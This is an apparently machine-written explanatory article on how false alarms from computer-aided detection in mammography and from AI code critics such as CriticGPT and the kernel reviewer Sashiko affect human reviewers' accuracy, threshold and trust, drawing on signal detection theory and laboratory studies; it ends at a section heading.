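# How false alarms from AI critics affect the people who review AI work

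## What computer-aided detection and AI critics do, and how their errors are counted

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a medical image for a human reader to check. An AI critic is an AI model that writes out possible flaws in a piece of text or code, often the output of another AI model, for a reviewer to judge. Each mark on an image or point in a critique is a flag, and a flag where there is no disease or flaw is a false alarm. False alarms take time to check, but it is harder to tell whether they also make people worse at finding real flaws. Radiologists have studied this question for more than two decades, mostly on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), while experiments on AI critics go back only a few years.

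Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, describe a woman whose screening mammogram had several CAD marks in the right breast. One was on a group of calcifications, specks of calcium that sometimes accompany an early cancer. The clinic recalled her for further tests, and a needle biopsy showed a benign condition of the gland tissue. Mayo and colleagues say she could have avoided the biopsy if the false mark was the reason for the recall, but it may not have been. In their sample, the program had put false marks on 200 of the 242 mammograms without cancer (83%). Of the 18 women radiologists had recalled needlessly, 15 had marks (also 83%). Marks were therefore no more common among the needless recalls than among cancer-free women in general, though 18 recalls are too few to support a firm conclusion.

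The code example comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers review each other's changes ("patches"). In March 2026 the engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer that comments on patches sent to the kernel mailing lists. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, mirabilos (2026) mocked the idea that a 20% rate of false positives was acceptable. A developer who posts as pbonzini replied that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one recent series of patches, including a few small bugs, but also linked to a Sashiko report of a bug that could not occur in the code as it stood. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Stoakes (2026), a kernel maintainer who helps decide which changes go in, described a similar mixture on his own patches. Some comments were about real bugs, which he went off to fix, but Sashiko had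 also got "quite a bit wrong".

### The purpose of the marks

In June 1998 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, announced that it had approved the first CAD program for screening mammograms, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker (FDA, 1998). The FDA estimated that routine screening in the United States missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. In about half of the missed cases the radiologist had overlooked visible signs, and in the other half the signs looked benign. A program that marks places on a mammogram without interpreting them could help mainly with the signs that radiologists overlooked.

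*Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, describes how the program worked. A laser scanner digitised the films. One algorithm then searched for calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set brightness, and another searched for masses, larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. The program marked calcifications with triangles and masses with asterisks. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) compared the result to a spellchecker.

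CAD was designed for the radiologist to read the films in the usual way first, then switch on the marks and recheck those places on the original films. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, add that radiologists must not drop a finding of their own because the software didn't mark it. If everyone follows these rules, CAD can only add to the cancers the radiologist has found. In the manufacturer's studies that supported the approval, detection rose from about 80 to almost 88 cancers in 100, although records from US clinics later cast doubt on the gain.

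*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites early tests in which ImageChecker correctly marked around 90% of cancers and put an average of 2.06 marks on each case. The share of cancer-free mammograms with at least one mark was 64% in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) and 82% in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test with 19 radiologists. Radiologists who use CAD therefore have to dismiss most of its marks. In one study that Nover and colleagues cite, they rejected 97.4% of them.

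### Why AI developers want critics

OpenAI trains its chat models partly on the preferences of people it calls AI trainers, who compare several answers from a model. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI argues that as the models improve, their mistakes become subtler and the trainers overlook more of them, which makes the training signal worse. OpenAI therefore trained CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code, to assist the trainers.

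Another reason is the rapid growth of machine-written code, which *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) argues has made automated review a pressing need. But automated reviewers miss bugs too. On the 1,800 review tasks in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change joined the main code, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The paper concludes that a human still has to take part. Code review therefore divides the work as mammography does, with software flagging possible problems for a person to judge.

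### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no judgement about a case has four possible outcomes. Flagging a real flaw is a hit, and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging a sound case is a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged is a correct pass. The same outcomes apply to the machine and to the person who uses it, and it helps to count them separately. A machine miss is a real flaw that the machine didn't flag, whatever the person did next.

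The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary screening mammograms. It assumes that 10 of the women have cancer, that CAD correctly marks nine of those cancers, and that it marks the mammograms of 64% of the healthy women, as in Gilbert and colleagues' sample.

| | Marked by CAD | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 (hits) | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| No cancer | 634 (false alarms) | 356 (correct passes) | 990 |
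| Total | 643 | 357 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cancers or flaws that the machine or person finds, here 9 of 10, or 90%. (Machine-learning papers call this "recall", which is unrelated to recalling a woman for more tests.) Specificity is the share of sound cases that correctly pass, here 356 of 990, or 36%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. If each marked mammogram counts as one flag, it is 9 of 643, or 1.4%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have a real cancer or flaw, here 1%.

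Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same software read films from 500 women with cancer and 500 healthy women, it would produce 450 hits and 320 false alarms, so 58% of the marked films would now show a cancer. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because researchers have to add extra cancers to their test sets to have enough to study. Half of the 60 cases in Alberdi and colleagues' test set were cancers, compared with under 1% in ordinary screening. Gilbert and colleagues addressed this in training by having readers practise on sets with 25% cancers at first and 5% at the end, so that they got used to dismissing marks.

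Some disagreements about false alarms are about what to count. Radiology Today published a calculation in which about four of 1,000 women screened have cancer and the radiologist may miss one of the four. CAD puts two false marks on each mammogram, which makes 2,000 false marks for the one cancer it might add, or 500 for each cancer present. People also disagree about what to count in code review. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee, reports that supporters of Sashiko cite a hit rate of about 60% and that Stoakes objects that this is the rate per review. By that measure, a review with one correct comment and four wrong ones would count as a success. Programmers also tend to use "false positive rate" for the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision, while in statistics it means the share of sound cases that get a flag. In the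 table, these two figures are 98.6% and 64%, respectively.

Sensitivity also depends on which flaws go into the test. In the screening round studied by Gilbert and colleagues, ImageChecker marked 80 of the 85 cancers that the original radiologists had found. Of the 230 cancers that came to light later, it marked 39 on the earlier films, or 17%. Many of those films may have shown nothing to mark. Still, the purpose of a second look is to catch what the first one missed, and a headline sensitivity of 90% is weak evidence of how well a tool does that. The gap between 79.6% and 64.2% in the code benchmark is in the same direction.

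It is also harder to establish that code is sound than to settle whether a woman had cancer, which a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can usually do. Gushchin could show that Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 known bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed, but he wrote that false positives were much harder to measure and asked for a vetted collection of perfect changes. Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any perfect changes. Some comments are also neither right nor plainly wrong. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study at the software company Atlassian, counts a comment as hallucinated if it has no grounding in the actual code. By that definition, a complaint about something trivial is not a hallucination, and perhaps neither is pbonzini's bug that can't happen yet. Papers can also use the same terms in opposite ways. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses "false negative" for correct code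 that an AI reviewer rejects, which is a false alarm in the table's terms.

### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 functions with a bug and 100 without. She rejects 80 of the buggy ones and 10 of the sound ones. Her manager then complains that bugs are being missed, so she starts rejecting anything that looks slightly odd. Now she rejects 90 of the buggy functions and 20 of the sound ones. She has lowered her threshold, the amount of suspicion she needs before she calls something a flaw. Her discrimination, meaning how well she separates flawed cases from sound ones at any threshold, hasn't changed.

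Signal detection theory puts numbers on the two. It assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, that the impressions from sound and from flawed cases form two bell curves of equal width, and that she reports a flaw when the impression exceeds her threshold. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where the hit rate is her sensitivity, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases she rejects, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The measure of discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The measure of threshold, c, is the distance from the point midway between them, positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to report flaws and negative for one who reports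 them readily. Before the complaint her d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and her c is 0.22. Afterwards d' is still 2.12, and c is −0.22.

A rise in misses is ambiguous for the same reason. If she went from 80 hits to 70 and still rejected 10 sound functions, d' would fall to 1.81, a loss of discrimination. If her wrong rejections also dropped to five or six, d' would stay at about 2.12, and she would only have become more reluctant to reject functions. Readers can't tell which happened from a study that reports only missed flaws. Many studies of mammogram readers measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the reader finds a random flawed case more suspicious than a random sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

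A change in the reviewer's threshold can do harm even if discrimination stays the same. Among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, the reviewer's shift would raise the number of cancers found from eight to nine and the number of needless recalls from 99 to 198.

### Three claims about harm

Replying to Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, an LWN reader who posts as iabervon doubted the usual assumption that developers fix the real bugs, ignore the false ones, and lose only time. Developers don't react correctly to every comment, iabervon argued, so a convincing false alarm could lead them to break working code, and true reports could get lost among the false ones. Paf, who had yet to see Sashiko firmly assert a bug and be wrong, thought the worry was overblown.

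One claim about false alarms is that they make people report flaws that are not there. Another is that they make people miss real flaws, for instance by using up their attention or teaching them to ignore the machine. A third claim, often confused with these, is that the machine's misses make people miss real flaws, because reviewers take the absence of a flag to mean there is no flaw. Researchers call acting on a flag compliance and acting on the absence of one reliance. The common term automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail, covers both mistaken compliance and mistaken reliance, so a finding of automation bias doesn't show whether the machine's false alarms or its misses caused the harm.

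These claims need different comparisons. To test whether false flags lead people to report flaws that aren't there, an experimenter compares sound cases with and without a false flag. To show that false alarms cause people to miss real flaws, the experimenter must vary the false alarms while keeping the machine's treatment of the real flaws the same. The machine's failure to flag a flaw does harm if people do worse on unflagged flaws with the machine than without it.

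A miss and a false alarm can occur on the same mammogram. Alberdi and colleagues point out that CAD can miss a cancer either by leaving the film blank or by marking only the wrong places, and the second kind of miss is also a false alarm. If the reader then judges the film normal, the wrong marks may have drawn her attention away from the cancer, or the unmarked area may have seemed safe. Their own experiment studied the effect of missing marks. They included 20 cancers that CAD had failed to mark, and kept the share of cancer-free films without marks at 27%, within the range of an earlier trial, so that a change in false alarms would not affect the result.

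### How far the comparison with critiques holds

In both fields, a person looks for something uncommon, a machine directs attention to particular places, and the person makes the decision. These similarities are enough to make the mammography record informative about AI critics, but the degree of rarity differs. Fewer than one screening mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer, while pbonzini's one series of patches had six things worth changing. A reviewer who often finds that the machine is right has less reason to ignore it.

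The larger difference is that a critique includes reasons. A triangle on a mammogram film doesn't explain why the software marked that spot, though later versions drew a bigger mark where the evidence was stronger. In one of OpenAI's examples, code meant to keep users inside a folder called "/safedir" only tests whether a file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get around the test with a similarly named folder. A reviewer can check this in a minute with a folder called "/safedir2", whereas checking a mark on a mammogram may require a needle biopsy.

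The reasons an AI critic gives can also mislead reviewers. *ConceptRM* (2026), a paper on filtering AI review comments, warns that false critiques often sound persuasive and authoritative, so junior developers may accept them blindly and senior ones must work to disprove them. Each flag also takes much more work to review than a mark on a mammogram. Mayo and colleagues cite a study in which each mark on a mass took radiologists an extra 7.3 seconds and each mark on calcifications 3.2 seconds. In mirabilos's thread, a developer posting as pm215 described having to work out what a bogus code report is suggesting, establish that it is wrong, and dismiss it. Earlier in the thread, pm215 had called false positives from a tool a pure loss. pbonzini had disagreed because a mistaken report can show that the code needs an explanatory comment, a benefit that a false mark on a mammogram doesn't have.

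The protection that checking gives depends on the task. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on short answers with errors that could each be located in one place, and acknowledges that real mistakes may be spread over many parts of an answer. It adds that on an extremely complex task, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the work correctly.

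## Theory: how false alarms could change a reviewer's threshold, attention and trust

A reviewer might respond to a machine that raises many false alarms in four main ways. Each should produce a different pattern of errors.

| Response | Errors that should become more common | Errors that may become less common |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts false flags | Sound cases reported as flawed | Missed flaws that the machine flagged |
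| Discounts all flags | Missed flaws that the machine flagged | Sound cases reported as flawed |
| Spends her time on flagged places and stops searching early | Missed flaws that the machine did not flag | None in particular |
| Treats silence as an all-clear | Missed flaws that the machine did not flag | Sound cases reported as flawed |

Reviewers may accept a false flag because they treat the mark as a diagnosis. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues quote a mammogram reader who said of one case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but who would probably recall the woman after seeing the mark. In signal detection terms, the mark lowered the reader's threshold. Treating marks as diagnoses will also catch some real cancers, and it can produce right answers for the wrong reasons. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence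 in visual quality control* (2023), a study of people who used AI highlights to inspect items for faults, points out that an inspector who blindly trusted the AI would correctly reject a faulty item even if the highlight was on the wrong part of it.

If most flags are false, a reviewer may instead stop taking any of them seriously. Wickens and Colcombe call this the cry-wolf effect in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper on cockpit warnings. A reviewer who ignores every flag should still find as many flaws as she would alone, so she loses only the machine's help. She would do worse than she would alone only if a flag made her less suspicious of the place it marked. Alberdi and colleagues describe how this could happen when a correct mark on a cancer that is hard to interpret sits among several obviously false marks. The reader may dismiss all the marks,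 including the one on an area that would have worried her on an unmarked film.

False flags also take time and attention away from the rest of the case. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe how false prompts can lead to an incomplete search by causing time pressure and mental overload. This can happen even when radiologists don't trust the machine. They tend to look for an explanation for every mark, including the wrong ones, and may have less time left for unmarked areas. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and warns that limited attention, motivation or training can stop overseers from detecting signs of a problem.

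A reviewer who assumes that unflagged work is sound will miss unflagged flaws too, either because she searches that work less carefully or because she notices something doubtful and lets it go. But she should also make fewer false reports, because the missing flag also reassures her about sound work that looks doubtful. A study that records both misses and false reports can therefore help show whether reviewers miss flaws because they are wrongly reassured or because they lack time.

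The machine's misses cause the direct harm here, and false alarms are involved because of how designers set the machine's threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, note that designers usually try to minimize misses, which makes most decision aids prone to false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe add that when the events to be detected are rare, keeping misses low leads to even more false alarms. The resulting machine is often wrong when it flags something and almost always right when it doesn't, so its users may learn to ignore its flags and to trust it when it flags nothing.

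### Compliance and reliance

The engineer Joachim Meyer proposed that compliance with flags and reliance on silence are two separate kinds of trust. His experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested the distinction. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he analysed how a person ought to respond to warnings. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler summarise the result in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Compliance should depend on the precision of the flags, reliance should depend on the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are sound), and neither should depend on the other's measure.

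A person can therefore doubt a machine's flags and still trust it when it flags nothing, without contradiction. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever she makes toast may ignore it at breakfast and still sleep soundly when it is quiet.

If trust were a single attitude, false alarms would also make people doubt the machine's silence. They would then check unflagged cases more carefully and might find more of the flaws the machine missed. Whether false alarms help in this way depends on how separate the two kinds of trust are in practice. Wiczorek and colleagues found in an experiment that low precision reduced reliance, so the two kinds are not completely separate.

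The theory also doesn't specify what acting on a flag involves. Wiczorek and Meyer point out that people can re-check a case instead of accepting or ignoring the machine's output. A programmer who can test a reported bug in a minute doesn't have to decide how far to trust the report, so low precision should mainly waste her time.

### How much a mark or its absence changes the risk

Suppose a machine marks 90% of mammograms with cancer and 70% of normal ones. Among 1,000 mammograms, five of them with cancer, it marks on average 4.5 cancers and 696.5 of the 995 normal cases. A woman with a marked mammogram therefore has a 4.5 in 701 risk of cancer, or 0.64%. The 299 unmarked mammograms include half a cancer on average, a risk of 0.17%. The risk before the machine's reading was 0.5%, so a mark raises it by a little over a quarter, and the absence of a mark lowers it by two-thirds.

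A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of each signal without reference to prevalence. It is the share of cancers that give the signal divided by the share of normal cases that give it:

likelihood ratio of a mark = 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.29

likelihood ratio of silence = 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33

Multiplying the odds of cancer by the ratio gives the new odds. The odds start at 5 to 995, or 0.00503, and a mark raises them to 0.00646, which corresponds to the same 0.64% risk. A ratio of 1 would leave the risk unchanged. The ratio for a mark is close to 1 and the ratio for silence is much further from 1, so silence is the stronger evidence. Alberdi and colleagues make this point in their handbook chapter, where they suggest that an excess of false prompts may partly explain why readers rely on the absence of prompts.

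The next table compares this machine with one that marks the same 90% of cancers but only 10% of normal cases.

| | Marks 70% of normal cases | Marks 10% of normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Marked: cancers / normal cases | 4.5 / 696.5 | 4.5 / 99.5 |
| Risk if marked | 0.64% | 4.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a mark | 1.29 | 9 |
| Unmarked: cancers / normal cases | 0.5 / 298.5 | 0.5 / 895.5 |
| Risk if unmarked | 0.17% | 0.06% |
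| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.33 | 0.11 |

With the more precise machine, a mark multiplies the odds by nine and silence divides them by nine, so the two signals are equally strong. The extra false alarms weaken both signals, but the mark far more. A mark then multiplies the odds by only 1.29, while silence still divides them by three.

More false alarms therefore make the absence of a mark slightly less trustworthy, even if the machine misses no more cancers, because fewer healthy women are left in the unmarked group. But the negative predictive value falls only from 99.94% to 99.83%. A reader could hardly notice that from experience, though she would soon notice that the machine had begun to mark most normal films.

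These figures count a mammogram as either marked or unmarked and ignore where the marks are. Suppose we divide each woman's films into 100 patches, and the machine puts two false marks on every healthy woman's films. It then marks 2% of healthy patches. If it also marks 90% of cancerous patches, the likelihood ratio of a mark on a patch is 45. So CAD can be a good guide to where to look even if it is poor evidence of which women have cancer.

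### Is it a mistake to trust silence?

The rules for CAD forbid readers to drop a finding because it has no mark. Alberdi and colleagues argue in the handbook chapter that this rule may be "normatively incorrect", meaning that readers could make better decisions by taking a missing mark into account. A missing mark is evidence if it cuts the odds of cancer by two-thirds. They accept that the rule is simple to teach, but they doubt that readers can follow it, because the reaction to a missing mark may be involuntary.

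A reader could also follow the rule exactly and still miss more cancers. Working alone, she might recall a woman with a doubtful mammogram to be safe. If she knows the machine will check the same mammogram, she may provisionally pass it and wait to see whether the machine marks it. If no mark appears, the woman is not recalled, even though the reader has not dropped a finding.

Bornefalk (2006), in *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms*, argues that radiologists who use CAD as a second reader should be stricter on their first look. He modelled this process and looked for the thresholds that gave the lowest total cost of missed cancers and false positives. Under very general conditions, the best initial threshold was higher with CAD than without it. He then fitted the model to a study of 12,860 women and estimated that a stricter first look could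 have cut recalls for masses by 15%, with a relative loss of sensitivity of only about 1.5%. For calcifications, the figures were 7% and 0.2%. He stressed that the results were mainly qualitative, but they show that a policy with a lower total cost can find fewer cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) give a practical reason for the same shift. A screening programme can only handle so many recalls, so if CAD leads to extra ones, readers have to become stricter about others. They call this "normative reliance" and distinguish it from complacency, a word they think blames the user too readily. People may knowingly depend on an imperfect machine to save attention for other work. Calling them complacent requires a standard for how much checking is worthwhile. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one for a flight simulation in which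 one of several tasks is automated. When applied to earlier data, it rated the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation as less economical, so the defence that users are just saving attention doesn't always hold.

I think the best argument against trusting silence is that the machine's misses aren't spread evenly.

Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD tended to miss the same cancers that readers miss unaided. The likelihood ratio of 0.33 is an average over easy and difficult cancers, but readers mostly need help with the difficult ones. If the machine marks only 70% of the cancers that look doubtful to a reader, and also 70% of the healthy cases that look doubtful, the absence of a mark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should give it no weight. She may not learn this from experience. According to the handbook chapter, readers most easily learn to recognise the machine's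 failures in the kinds of case they judge reliably themselves, where they least need to.

Even a reader who correctly judges how much the absence of a mark lowers the chance of cancer can find fewer cancers with the machine. Suppose she finds 80% of cancers when she reads carefully, and 40% when she skims in half the time. Without the machine, she reads all 1,000 mammograms carefully and finds four of the five cancers. With the machine that marks 70% of normal cases, she reads the marked mammograms carefully and skims the 299 unmarked ones. She now finds 3.6 of the 4.5 marked cancers and 0.2 of the 0.5 unmarked ones, or 3.8 in total. Her sensitivity drops from 80% to 76%, but she saves the time of about 150 careful readings. If she uses that time to screen another 150 women, she can expect to find 0.6 more cancers, compared with the 0.2 she lost by skimming. Skimming is therefore sensible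 for the clinic, even though it halves the chance that she finds a cancer the machine failed to mark.

She could also spend the saved time on the marked mammograms. To make up for the loss, she would have to raise her detection rate on them from 80% to between 84% and 85%. False alarms make this harder because they leave less of the saved time for each marked mammogram. With 701 marked, she would have about a fifth more time for each. If the machine marked only 10% of normal cases, she would skim 896 mammograms and could spend more than five times as long on each of the 104 marked ones.

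Economists have studied the same problem with models of a rational user whose attention is limited. In the model in *Human and machine* (Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2020), a machine's input always improves the user's overall accuracy but can make one type of error, such as false positives, more common. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), the user can pay for more information after she has seen the AI's advice. The paper proves that when there are only two possible states, such as cancer and no cancer, advice never lowers the average value of her final decisions. This average weighs each type of error by how much harm it does, so sensitivity can still fall. The proof also assumes that she knows how accurate the advice is.

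With three or more states, the guarantee fails. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a patient has a 30% chance of being at low risk (treatment is worth 1), a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful (−3), and a 10% chance of being severely ill (3). Without advice, the doctor would pay for tests before deciding. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them. Her decisions get worse on average, but she is still better off overall because she saves the cost of testing.

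Code review usually involves more than two states, since a change may be sound or have any of several flaws, some much more serious than others. Chen and colleagues describe a four-state problem in which advice draws the user's attention away from the most important distinctions and towards a less important one. They also show that wherever some advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first makes decisions worse and only later improves them.

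## Laboratory experiments with alarms and visual search

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set how often a machine raises false alarms and how often it misses targets, then randomly assign people to different versions. If people make more errors with one version, the machine caused the difference. Most participants in these experiments are students who learn the task in minutes.

### Alarms during another task

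Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two jobs at once. The students used a joystick to stop a target on a screen from drifting away, and they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge's allowed range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, changed every 30 seconds. In half of the 80 scored trials, the gauge left this range and the student had to press a key.

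One group of students had no aid, and the others had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice. One aid was perfect. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures, but it also announced a failure in 32 of the 40 trials that had none. The miss-prone aid announced only eight of the 40 failures and never raised a false alarm. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. The false-alarm-prone aid's false-alarm rate of 80% is close to the share of cancer-free mammograms that computer-aided detection (CAD) marks.

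The last two columns of this table follow from the rates at which the students agreed with each aid. Dixon and colleagues don't give these rates for the unaided group.

| Aid | Discrimination (d') | Seconds to respond to an announced failure | Failures missed | Sound trials reported as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (same trials, no announcement) | – | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 | 4% | 7% |
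| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 | 7% | 30% |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 | 4% | 18% |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as the group with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. These false reports caused most of the drop in their discrimination, and they missed only slightly more failures than the other aided groups. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people accept false flags more strongly than the claim that they ignore true ones.

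False alarms also reduced reliance, meaning users' willingness to treat silence as an all-clear. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick errors early in each trial, before any alarm or failure, and found an average error of 243 in this group, compared with 131 or less in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. The students were evidently watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Misses had a narrower effect. Users of the miss-prone aid also tracked worse, but they responded to its alarms as quickly as users of the perfect aid.

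Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms damaged both kinds of trust. The voice interrupted the group that heard false alarms far more often than the others. People also notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms may lead them to regard the whole machine as unreliable. Or they may have been glancing at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, although that should have made them respond faster, and they responded more slowly.

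*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports a much larger rise in missed failures. In the experiment, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects, and watched gauges that showed ten failures. One imperfect aid produced three false alarms and one miss, and another produced three misses and one false alarm.

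When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. When they were busy inspecting a target, pilots without an aid caught 92% of failures, those with the miss-prone aid 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid 42%. Eye tracking suggests that pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid missed more failures than those with the miss-prone aid because they responded to alerts more slowly. In busy periods, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with four seconds for pilots with the miss-prone aid. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the slower group then spent about another seven and a half seconds checking whether the alert was true. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so slow responses could easily become misses.

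This strongly supports the cry-wolf effect, though it rests on about ten pilots per group and a handful of failures each. It also suggests that the effect depends on workload. In quiet periods, the false-alarm-prone aid did not noticeably reduce how much the pilots watched the gauges. They spent 11% of their viewing time on them, about the same as pilots without an aid (13%) and nearly twice as much as those with the perfect aid (6%).

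*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that an aid less than 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. The imperfect aids in both experiments are less reliable than that. But the rule is hard to apply to screening, where the share of correct verdicts depends mostly on healthy cases. In the first section's example of 1,000 mammograms, CAD is right on 36.5%, while a machine that never marked anything would be right on 99%.

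### False alarms with the misses held nearly constant

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested the two kinds of trust with aids that made both types of error. Wiczorek and colleagues had first reported the experiment, less fully, in 2012. Sixty students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and judged whether each grid contained a 3. Half of the grids did. Before each grid, the aid showed a red signal to indicate a 3 or a green signal to indicate none.

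In two of the four groups, green was right 90% of the time, while red was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. These figures imply that the less precise aid showed red on 31% of the grids without a 3, and the more precise aid on 5%. Both caught about nine in ten of the 3s, so they differed almost only in their false alarm rates.

With the more precise aid, a green signal made students more reluctant to report a 3 than they were without an aid. With the less precise aid, green had no detectable effect on their threshold, although green was equally trustworthy with both aids. In the other two groups, red was right 90% of the time, while green was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students' responses to red did not detectably differ between these two groups, but with 15 students in each, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

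These results weaken two of the explanations that Dixon and colleagues gave. False alarms caused no extra interruptions, because every grid came with a signal. The aid's misses were as visible as its false alarms, because the students learned after each answer whether they were right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than reporting one that isn't there, and may stop relying on a machine at any sign of a problem.

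False alarms can therefore protect people from the machine's misses, but people then lose its help. In the groups where one of the signals was right only 75% of the time, d' was 1.41 in the second unaided block and 1.46 in the aided block that came next. Students would have scored 1.93 if they had always followed the aid. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) notes that most studies find such underuse.

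An aid's threshold for raising an alarm can also influence its user's threshold. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 novices look for mines in sonar images with an aid that had the same discrimination at two settings. At one setting it flagged 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other it flagged 24% and missed 10%. Participants who didn't know the false-alarm rate reported mines more readily at the second setting, as though they had adopted the aid's threshold. Their discrimination at that setting was worse than in their second block without an aid, but not significantly worse than at the setting with fewer false alarms. The study is good evidence of a change in threshold, but weak evidence that false alarms reduce discrimination.

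### Searching for rare targets

In the gauge, digit and sonar experiments, half of the trials contained a target. Real flaws are often much rarer, and rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

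People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Later experiments found that rarity didn't change people's ability to tell targets from other items, but it made them more reluctant to report a target. They also stopped searching sooner, and eye tracking showed that when they missed a target, they had usually stopped before looking at it. Telling them to slow down didn't remove the effect.

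The evidence on specialists is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite a study in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer to a clinic's ordinary work over six months, and readers missed more of them than they did when cancers were common. In another study, prevalence had hardly any effect on how well readers detected abnormalities such as lung nodules and rib fractures.

A reviewer of mostly sound work may therefore stop searching early, with or without a machine. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) examined whether a machine's marks make people stop even earlier. In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, they tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers searching for a target hidden in visual noise. Some observers had a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors.

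In one of the two experiments, the marks mainly showed where the target might be. CAD improved discrimination overall, but its users missed unmarked targets more often than people without CAD missed comparable targets. In the other experiment, the marks helped to identify the target. CAD brought no overall benefit, but its users did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. CAD users looked at a smaller share of the display in both experiments, so searching less of it did not always lead to more misses.

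People may have spent their time on marked places and stopped early, or they may have taken the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there. The eye movements fit both explanations equally well. Because the machine both raised false alarms and missed targets, the first experiment can't show which kind of error led people to find fewer unmarked targets.

### A false mark on a film with an unmarked cancer

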